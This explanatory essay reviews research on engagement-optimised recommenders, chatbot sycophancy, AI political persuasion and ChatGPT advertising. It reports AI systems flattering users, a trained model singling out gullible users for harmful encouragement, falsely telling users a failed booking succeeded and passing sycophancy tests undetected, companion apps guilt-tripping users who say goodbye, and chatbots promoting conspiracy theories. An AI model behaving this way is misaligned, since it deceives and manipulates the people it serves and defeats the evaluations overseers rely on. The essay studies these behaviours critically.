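Simulated users change as much as they are programmed to, so only experiments with people can show whether the danger is large. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four such experiments with 8,883 Americans on a website that looked like YouTube. In three of them, people watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, the site offered four videos drawn from YouTube's own recommendations. One group got an even mix of the two sides, while the other got three videos that agreed with the video they had just watched and one that didn't.

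The slanted lists made liberals' viewing choices 6 percentage points more liberal and conservatives' 12 points less liberal. These shifts don't show that their tastes had changed, because even random choices would have shifted by about 12 points.

Political opinions barely changed. Most effects were indistinguishable from zero, and the largest clear one was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, among moderates who had started with a conservative video about the minimum wage. The experiments were large enough to detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. The fourth experiment gave people a fixed sequence of videos that either became steadily more extreme or stayed equally extreme, and which type they watched made no difference to their opinions.

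This is strong evidence that half an hour of slanted recommendations does not radicalise most viewers. It is weaker evidence against Russell's argument, because the researchers set the slant by hand instead of training a system to find whatever would change each viewer. They also measured opinions about policy, while a recommender gains from changing what people want to watch. A viewer could come to prefer angry videos about the minimum wage without changing her mind about how high it should be.

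### What people click on and what they say they want

Clicks may be a poor record of preferences even if the preferences never change. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected two sets of posts for each of 806 Twitter users: the first ten in the user's ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. They then showed each user their 20 posts in random order and asked whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

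People rated posts in the ranked feed only slightly higher overall than the newest posts, by 0.06 standard deviations, and rated the ranked political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than the newest political ones. The ranked political posts also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. The ranking therefore seems to give people more political anger than they say they want, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed.

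The researchers also reordered the posts by how much people said they wanted them. This reduced anger and partisan hostility, but almost entirely by removing posts from the other side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. The researchers had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, while a platform would have many more, perhaps including polite posts from political opponents.

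A recommender can change its users' stated preferences too, so asking them what they want may not show whether it serves them. After 20 sensational stories, the user of the news app might sincerely say that she wants more of them. A system rewarded for favorable survey answers could also gain by changing people so that they gave more favorable answers, and chatbots trained on users' ratings have a similar incentive.

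More recent work compares feeds with people's broader values, such as tradition or caring for others, which are probably harder for a feed to change. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, made this comparison for 715 American users of X. The values expressed by the accounts that people followed matched their own fairly well (average correlation 0.30). But the values that the ranking promoted among those accounts' posts had a correlation of −0.15 with the user's own, so the ranking tended to favour posts expressing values the user cared less about. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and when the study was repeated the Republican figure was slightly positive.

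Replies may explain part of this. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that didn't, and X's formula gives replies a lot of weight. A user who argues with a post could therefore get more posts like it, argue with those as well, and end up with a feed she dislikes. Her engagement would rise much as it does in the news app, even though her tastes had not changed. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested whether this happens, and their behavioral data contain only 961 reactions from 149 users.

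### What short experiments can miss

A preference shift could be too slow for an experiment like the YouTube one to detect. Suppose each sensational item raised the news app user's click rate by 0.1 percentage points instead of 5. Five items would take her from 30% to 30.5%, a change too small for any experiment of ordinary size to detect, but 600 would take her to 90%. Milli and colleagues cite an estimate that people see about 30 posts each time they use Twitter, so she would reach 90% in 20 visits. The real effect per post could also be zero, or fade overnight.

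Other effects build up outside the user's mind. A ranked feed influences which accounts they follow, as Gauthier and colleagues found on X, and what people post, because writers learn what gets attention. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people leaves those writers' incentives unchanged. Liu and colleagues add that they could have missed a small group of very susceptible viewers, and that YouTube may have fixed a more harmful version of its software before their study began.

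Some experiments now last longer. One described by Northwestern University (2026) compared three feeds over two months and about 20 million posts. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, the second put the newest first, and the third gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. The third feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. Like the six-month experiment by Stray and his colleagues, this is good evidence that a platform can change its ranking without driving people away. But measures of enjoyment and exposure don't show whether anyone's tastes changed.

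To test whether a recommender system changes people's tastes, a platform could randomly give some new users a recommender optimized for results over several months and others one optimized only for the next click. After a year, it would show everyone the same varied selection of posts, in random order, and compare what the two groups chose. If the long-term recommender had changed people's tastes, the groups should still choose differently when neither recommender was selecting the posts. The platform could then tell people how their feed had worked and ask whether they were happy with what they had come to like.

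## How chatbots trained for approval or attachment affect their users

A recommender system chooses among existing posts, but a chatbot writes each reply for one person, so training that rewards approval can affect its advice, opinions and tone. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse.

### Training on human ratings

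A language model first learns to predict text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company then turns it into the model behind ChatGPT:

1. Engineers train the model on ideal replies, written by people or by existing models.
2. They give it a message, and it writes several replies.
3. A set of reward signals scores each reply, for example on whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.
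4. Software adjusts the model so that replies like the high-scoring ones become more likely and replies like the low-scoring ones become less likely.

The last three steps repeat many times. Some ratings come from paid workers and some from users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. People can't rate millions of replies, so companies usually train a second model to predict human ratings and use its predictions as scores.

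The trouble is that people usually rate advice before they can know whether it was any good. Take the man with the poor restaurant plan. Suppose that honest criticism scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for users' approval, while praise scores 0.5 for quality and 0.9 for approval. The total score is

score = quality + w × approval

where w is the weight that engineers give to approval. If w is 0.5, honest criticism wins by 1.05 to 0.95. If w is 1, praise wins by 1.4 to 1.3, and training makes flattery more likely although nobody asked for it.

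Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training a model on ratings from its users carries an extra risk. A conversation often contains a good deal of information about the user, so the model can learn to please different users in different ways. With paid raters, it can learn only what pleases raters in general, because it has no information about the person who will score its reply.

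### Learning which users to flatter

Williams and colleagues tested this on a small model from Meta that already had safety training. They trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as taking drugs, and all of them rewarded it for encouraging them to give in. The model soon learned to do so.

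The researchers then had only 2% of the simulated users reward encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and kept giving everyone else sensible advice. It could tell the two groups apart from short descriptions of each user's character, which hinted that the 2% were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. The result held even without hints of gullibility. Standard tests for sycophancy found no difference between this model and the original.

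In another setting the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of the trip. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on standard tests, which made it look safer than it was.

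These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. The imaginary news app changed its user's tastes only if it planned many showings ahead, but a chatbot can learn to flatter just to raise its next rating, so a shorter planning period would not prevent flattery.

The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers programmed some users to reward terrible advice, so it shows what training does with such ratings, not how many real people give them. There is some evidence that real people do. *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*, a news report in The Decoder, describes a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In rare cases, conversations undermined people's ability to make their own decisions, and those people at first rated the conversations positively. This doesn't show that Claude had learned to single them out.

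### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing it on Friday the 25th, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is like raising w in the restaurant example. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum, OpenAI said that it had "focused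 too much on short-term feedback".

Before its release, the updated model did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' reaction and later called this the wrong decision. The new signal had rewarded replies that people liked, and the A/B test measured much the same thing, so it was unlikely to reveal the problem.

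OpenAI wrote its account within days and called it an early assessment, so the account doesn't establish how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the episode, quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who thinks training on such data at all is risky. But OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so a company that ignored these clicks would miss real faults.

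### How often chatbots take the user's side

Sycophancy was common across chatbots, not only in one faulty update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 models from several companies endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. In one case described by The Decoder, someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up.

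Those tests took place between March and August 2025, and newer models may do better. Anthropic used software to look for sycophancy in conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to results quoted on the blog of Willison (2026), a software developer. After Anthropic added training data on personal guidance, its Opus 4.7 model was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved in other areas too.

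The 9% and 51% figures are not comparable, because Cheng and colleagues picked disputes in which the user was at fault, while most people who ask for guidance have done nothing wrong. Anthropic also measured its own product, using its own definition of sycophancy. The drop from one model to the next is more informative, because it suggests that a company can train its models to be less sycophantic.

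### What agreement does to people's judgement

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues had instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified, and another to treat it as unreasonable and unjustified.

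People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 25% more in the right, about one point on a seven-point scale. They were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. In the experiments with imaginary disputes, people responded to agreement much the same way whether they thought it came from a person or an AI system.

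The comparison may overstate the effect of sycophancy. One chatbot sided with the user and the other sided against them, so the difference combines the effects of agreement and criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test a neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's point of view less, than a conversation with the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but the result suggests that criticism from the comparison chatbot in their study explains part of the effect they found.

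The same team ran a longer trial in which 1,364 American adults either had 12 conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot or used none. Chatbot users discussed something unwise they had done or were considering, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. The gap between these two inclinations was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than for people with the neutral chatbot.

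This shift in whom people want to turn to is small. People who used the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70 for the neutral group. But they spent just as much time with other people, and the chatbot didn't affect their general mood. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. Three weeks is too short to tell whether the effect would grow or wear off.

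Letting people choose their chatbot might not help. Another 500 people tried all three kinds without knowing which was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, which suggests that many of them wanted something other than advice. A company that sees only which chatbot people return to can't tell whether they return for useful advice or because they feel understood.

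### Companion apps and the goodbye

*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) summarises studies which found that models tuned to be warm and empathetic become more sycophantic and less reliable, and that users seldom notice sycophancy. The paper covers language models in general, but warmth is the main selling point of companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai, which offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or fictional character. Most of the companies behind these apps earn money from subscriptions, extra purchases or advertising, so they benefit when people use the apps for longer.

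In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how companion chatbots respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user, chat for four exchanges and then say goodbye, 200 times on each of six popular apps. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies to the goodbye used an emotional tactic to keep the user there, such as guilt or a hint of something exciting to come. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, never used these tactics.

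The tactics affect fewer conversations than those figures suggest, because many people leave without saying goodbye. In the researchers' data from Flourish, from an older chatbot called Cleverbot, and from an earlier experiment, between about 12% and 23% of conversations contained a farewell. If people on the other five apps behave similarly, roughly 4% to 9% of their conversations would include one of these replies. But farewells were much more common in long conversations, so the most devoted users probably see the most of these replies. The audit also can't show whether the companies planned the replies or the models learned them from fiction and past chats.

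To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies, chosen at random, and could stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you", with a plea to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
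| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Curiosity explained the extra time when the chatbot hinted at one more thing, and anger led people to send more messages after every tactic. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. The study also covered 250 conversations in which people had written back. In about three-quarters of them, the user repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite even after the chatbot had pretended to grab them.

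Here a design feature increased use without increasing enjoyment, which critics of social media have found hard to demonstrate. But this doesn't show that people craved the chatbot, since someone who writes "I really have to go" wants to leave. An extra minute is also a small effect, and in a later experiment the same tactics made people more likely to say they would give up the app. A company that tested only session length could still adopt them.

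### Loneliness, comfort and dependence

Many young people now use AI as a companion. The polling firm Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. In the median country, 33% had used AI as a companion or friend and 68% had asked it for advice. Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?*, a Portuguese report on the survey, says that those who had used AI as a companion had about 70% higher odds of severe loneliness than those who had not, after adjustment for other factors. If 25% of other young people were severely lonely, for example, about 36% of companion users would be.

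The survey can't show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. David Bickham, the lab's research director, said that lonely young people look for connection in chatbots, according to Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026). If so, companions might not cause loneliness and could even relieve it. In 14 of the countries, the survey ran online and did not select people at random, so the percentages are approximate.

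Experiments can separate the effects of using chatbots from differences in who chooses to use them, but the largest experiment on loneliness does so only partly. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at MIT and OpenAI had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

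On average, participants became very slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so both changes could be due to the season. Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the study, even after adjusting for their loneliness and dependence at the start. But participants chose how long to use it, and someone having a bad month may both feel lonelier and talk to a chatbot more.

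The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more reliable, and they don't support the fear that a more human-like chatbot creates more attachment. For a given amount of use, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, although the advantage faded among heavy users. People assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who chose their own topics. The trial used ChatGPT, a general assistant, and 71.5% of participants had never used a companion app, so it provides little evidence about people who think of a chatbot as a partner.

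Many users say that companions comfort them, and De Freitas and colleagues cite supporting evidence from their own earlier experiments, in which talking to a companion eased loneliness, largely because people felt heard. They also note that users described something like grief when Replika removed its erotic role-play feature. Those users evidently valued the companion and had not stayed just out of politeness. Their attachment also left them exposed to a company that could change the companion at any time.

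## How chatbots change opinions, and how much

A chatbot trained for approval tends to agree with people, but a campaign or company can instruct one to argue with them. Researchers have mostly tested the effect of such arguments on political opinions. In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discuss it in writing with a chatbot that argues for it, and then rate it again. A comparison group doesn't have this conversation. If the first group ends up at 60 on average and the comparison group at 50, the effect of the conversation is 10 points.

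### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments of this kind that collected 76,977 responses from British adults. The experiments covered 19 language models and 707 political issues, and the average conversation lasted nine minutes. The researchers varied the models, their training, their instructions and the information the models had about each person.

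| Change to the chatbot | Extra effect, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size but with different later training | 3.5 |
| Training for persuasion (freely downloadable models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Information about the person's views or background | 0.4 |

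The most effective training for persuasion resembled training for user approval, but it used changes of opinion instead of thumbs-up clicks. Researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching a much larger commercial model. The method helped commercial models much less.

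Giving the chatbot personal information about people made it only 0.4 points more persuasive, which is some evidence against the fear of targeted persuasion that Cambridge Analytica made famous. But a chatbot can already respond to whatever a person writes during the conversation, so this figure measures only the added effect of knowing more in advance.

Conversation itself seems to make chatbots more persuasive. Hackenburg and his colleagues found that chatting with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from the same model, an advantage of only about 3 points. Argyle (2025) found no evidence that either conversation or personal tailoring worked much better than one generic message. The two results may be compatible, because a smaller experiment could easily miss a 3-point difference.

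### Candidates and campaign advertisements

A team led by Hause Lin tested chatbots on voters before the 2024 American election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The conversations lasted about six minutes, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Supporters of Donald Trump moved almost 4 points out of 100 towards Kamala Harris, and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). About one in 25 of the Americans changed how they said they would vote, compared with one in ten in the other two countries. A third of the American effect remained after a month. The smaller American figure fits earlier evidence that voters in presidential elections are unusually hard to persuade.

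*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested chatbots and ordinary political advertisements on similar people, in an August 2025 experiment with 12,988 Americans. A video advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds raised support for making illegal immigrants eligible for cheaper in-state college tuition by 13.5 percentage points. Averaged across four chatbots, a conversation raised it by 20.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect and Grok 4 the smallest, though Grok 4's effect was still larger than the video's.

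The chatbots also did better than the video at turning people against a $15 minimum wage, shifting opinion by 13.6 percentage points compared with 5.9. That comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers had to adapt the video's figure from an earlier experiment.

These numbers look larger than those of Hackenburg and his colleagues partly because they count people instead of points on a scale. Someone who moves from neutral to slightly in favour counts as a new supporter. The chatbots also had more chance to make their case, with a median of 614 words per conversation, far more than a speaker can fit into a one-minute video. The experiment therefore doesn't show that chatbots persuade more per minute.

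### Champion debaters and professional fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared AI systems with people who are good at persuasion. British participants had a written conversation about one of ten policies, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI system. Most of the human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows effects in points out of 100, relative to a chat about something unrelated to politics.

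| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

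The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was small and could have been due to chance. No debater or member of the public had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

The canvassers also competed at raising money. They came from a firm that had collected £824,297 for Save the Children. Each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and one with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. People are probably more willing to give away a pound they have just received than to set up a monthly direct debit, so it isn't clear that AI would have the same lead in ordinary fundraising.

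Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

The remaining 1.9 points are evidence against the common objection that participants only tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear, because people are unlikely to keep that up for ten months. But the objection could still explain part of the much larger effect measured immediately after the conversation.

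### Persuasion by quantity of information

The AI seems to be more persuasive than the debaters mainly because it can produce more facts in the same conversation. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness.

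Hackenburg and colleagues had found that each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. At that rate, leaving out 25 claims should have reduced the restricted AI's persuasive effect by 7.5 points, but the restriction reduced it by only 4.2. This is a rough comparison between different experiments, but it suggests that later claims add less than earlier ones.

The chatbot gives many reasons, whereas a perfume commercial is supposed to work by association. Restricting the AI's replies lowered people's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell about half as much. In the 2025 experiments, some techniques that rely more on psychology, such as appealing to a person's moral values, worked worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

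The experiments can't show why a chatbot's long list of claims persuades people, so they don't establish that chatbots persuade by improving people's reasoning. People may be weighing each claim, or a long list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to them. But they may also take the length of the list as a sign that the case must be good, which is closer to the shortcuts that advertisers rely on.

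In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. But few people could inspect 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation, and participants were very bad at noticing false ones. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up.

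Hackenburg and his colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Chatbots with permission to lie could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory. People rated the chatbot that promoted it as more informative than the one that argued against it.

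However, instructing the chatbots to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and a later correction reversed the chatbots' effect on people's beliefs. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories. A company can therefore do a good deal to make its chatbot truthful, but a campaign running its own model may not want to.

Information may not fully explain why chatbots persuade people. Chen and colleagues told their models to provide information, using the instruction that had worked best in the 2025 experiments. It gave three of the models a small advantage at most, and it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7. Asking for facts evidently doesn't reliably make a model more persuasive, although a model may use many facts without being asked.

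People may also argue less with a machine. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments on questions such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people believed that AI has fixed opinions, so they saw little point in arguing. The same effect could have added to the AI's lead over the debaters if participants guessed from the long, instant replies that they were talking to a machine.

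### Eight weeks of covert argument

In nearly all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a topic that they might never have raised themselves. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

- One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy, but only when the topic came up naturally.
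- Another had an ordinary chatbot.
- The last had an ordinary chatbot and then a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, the covert argument produced a shift of 1 percentage point and the open conversation a shift of 21. Measured in standard deviations, the covert effect is about what the researchers would have found if one user in eleven had taken part in the open conversation and nobody else had changed their opinion.

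Timing may explain part of the gap, since the open conversation came at the end and its effect had less time to fade. Covert arguments may also be shorter or less direct than open ones. But the most likely reason is that most people don't often ask a chatbot about economic policy. Kalla and his co-authors conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to debate it.

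An effect of one percentage point can still be harmful. If a chatbot had the same effect across 50 million users, 500,000 people would change their answer, and the company would have to spend very little. Benn and Lazar worry about this kind of power.

### Why reaching people matters as much as persuading them

A campaign's total effect depends on how many people it reaches as well as on how far it moves each of them:

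votes gained = people reached × share of them persuaded

A chatbot can be more persuasive than a television advertisement and still win fewer votes, because fewer people engage with it. Suppose a city has a million voters. An advertisement reaches 600,000 of them and wins over 0.7%, or 4,200 people. That rate is roughly the average effect on voting intentions in the 2016 experiments by Coppock and his colleagues. A rival campaign's chatbot wins over 10% of the people who talk to it, about 14 times the advertisement's rate. It texts every voter, but only 1.7% reply, so it has 17,000 conversations and gains 1,700 votes, about 40% as many as the advertisement.

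*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports the 1.7% response rate from a real campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections. The campaign could match the advertisement by raising that rate to 4.2%. Improving the chatbot's arguments would not raise it, because people who ignore the text never see them.

For this reason, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) accounts for both whether voters receive a message and whether they accept it. Simon cites the paper's estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 for ordinary methods. This is a useful saving for a campaign, though not a revolutionary one.

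### Do laboratory results overstate real influence?

Simon thinks getting someone's attention is much harder than persuading them. Tadepalli adds that experiments give chatbots several advantages they rarely have elsewhere. Participants have agreed to read long messages, they tend to trust the chatbot, and their willingness to take part suggests they don't feel very strongly about the issue.

A real campaign would also have opponents who try to discredit the chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party, then had ChatGPT try to correct one of their beliefs about economic policy. The message reduced ChatGPT's effect by 28%, and those participants pushed back more.

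Tadepalli looked for signs of AI persuasion in the midterms and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet Republicans did badly. Polls also underestimated Democrats by about four points in important races. If Republicans had persuaded voters effectively at the last minute, the polls should have underestimated Republicans instead. He makes a similar point about foreign propaganda, noting that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

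His evidence about elections is weaker than it looks. Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. Most of the advertisements also tried to persuade in a different way from a conversation full of facts. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) describes one in which left-wing politicians in Greek costume hide inside a Trojan horse. The failure of such a video is little evidence about chatbots. The low response to campaign texts is better evidence, because those chatbots had a chance to talk to voters and most voters ignored them.

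Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks AI's advantage probably doesn't carry over outside the lab, but stresses that this is hard to know. Successful covert persuasion would leave few public traces, so the lack of news reports about it is only weak evidence that it isn't happening.

A better reply to the sceptics is that some AI systems already have people's attention. Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots every week, and some ask them about politics. The company behind such a chatbot doesn't have to get anyone to answer a text. The eight-week experiment is a much better guide to this kind of influence than the midterms, and it found a small effect.

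An AI system may also influence people while helping them with something else. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* describes a study in which about 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and fracking with the help of a deliberately biased AI system. Their opinions moved towards the system's position, whether it leaned left or right, and warnings about the bias made no difference. The system influenced them more than similar suggestions shown as fixed text did. Perhaps people accept an argument more easily when they have helped to write it.

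Every participant in that study wrote about a disputed issue, which isn't how most people use a writing assistant. Someone might use one for hundreds of work emails without ever mentioning fracking. But a company could bias its assistant on many subjects at once, and the eight-week experiment tested only one.

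## How advertising works inside AI assistants

If a chatbot can change someone's mind about the minimum wage, it can probably change her mind about a pair of shoes, and shoe companies will pay for that. Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant which running shoes to buy. The company behind the assistant could earn money from advertisers in three ways:

- The assistant answers as usual, and a separate system puts a labelled advertisement below the answer.
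- The assistant lists several pairs and puts a sponsored pair first, but describes them all neutrally.
- The company instructs the assistant to persuade her to choose the sponsored pair.

ChatGPT shows labelled advertisements below its answers. The most worrying experimental results come from chatbots that researchers instructed to persuade people, so those results don't show how ChatGPT's advertisements affect users.

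### How ChatGPT chooses an advertisement

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), adults see them on the free version and the low-cost Go plan, but not on more expensive plans. Free users can turn them off if they accept fewer messages a day. CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that by 21 October OpenAI was expanding the advertisements to 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* cites an analyst's estimate that only about 60,000 advertisers were active in early October.

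Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* summarises how the system works, from an account by OpenAI's engineers:

1. A language model called the orchestrator reads the conversation and writes one or more search queries for things the user might want to buy.
2. The system uses the queries to find possible advertisements, filters them and scores the rest.
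3. The best candidates enter an auction, which picks the winner and sets the price.

If a user asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and then about a shoe brand's new products, the orchestrator might search for hiking shoes, although the user never connected the two. The system often shows no ad, which the engineers count as a success. Advertisers can suggest the kinds of conversation that suit their product, but they can't insist on them and never see the queries.

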